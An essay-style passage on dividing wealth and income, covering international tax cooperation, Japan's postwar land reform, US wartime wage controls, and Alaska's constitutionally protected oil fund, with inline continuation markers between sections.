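Cooperation between countries has made it harder to hide wealth. More than 100 countries now exchange information on foreign bank accounts, and the EU Tax Observatory, a research group, estimates that offshore tax evasion has fallen by about two-thirds in ten years. Cooperation on tax rates is weaker. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for large companies, but the United States later obtained an exemption from key parts of the agreement for its own companies.

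Owners who stay can try to change the rules instead. A measure meant to limit an industry can easily enrich it, as happened with the free permits in Europe's emissions trading. A cap on personal wealth would leave individuals less money for lobbying but, as Stratford notes, would not reduce what companies can spend.

Incomes have sometimes become more equal at the expense of owners. Japan's land reform after 1945 redistributed an asset in fixed supply. The government bought land from landlords and sold it to their tenants, and inflation soon made what the landlords were paid almost worthless. The share of farmland worked by tenants fell from nearly half to about a tenth within five years. The reform didn't depend on growth, but American occupation forces backed it. In the United States, differences in pay narrowed sharply in the 1940s, partly because of wartime wage controls, and stayed narrow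 for some three decades after the controls ended. This suggests that a more equal division can last once people are used to it, although incomes were growing fast at the time.

A constitution can help protect an agreement from the next government. In 1976 Alaskans amended theirs to create the state's oil fund and to forbid politicians from spending its principal. The principal has survived, but the constitution doesn't guarantee the yearly dividend. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. But a constitutional rule is hard to change even when the division it protects is unfair.

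Alaska and Norway set up their funds while new money was coming in, so nobody had to give up income they already had. A country that expects growth to end could do the same by putting part of each year's increase in output into a public fund while output is still growing. If output per person grows by 1% a year and half of each increase goes to the fund, average income after the contribution still rises by about 0.5% a year. Once output is flat, the same contribution would have to come out of somebody's existing income.
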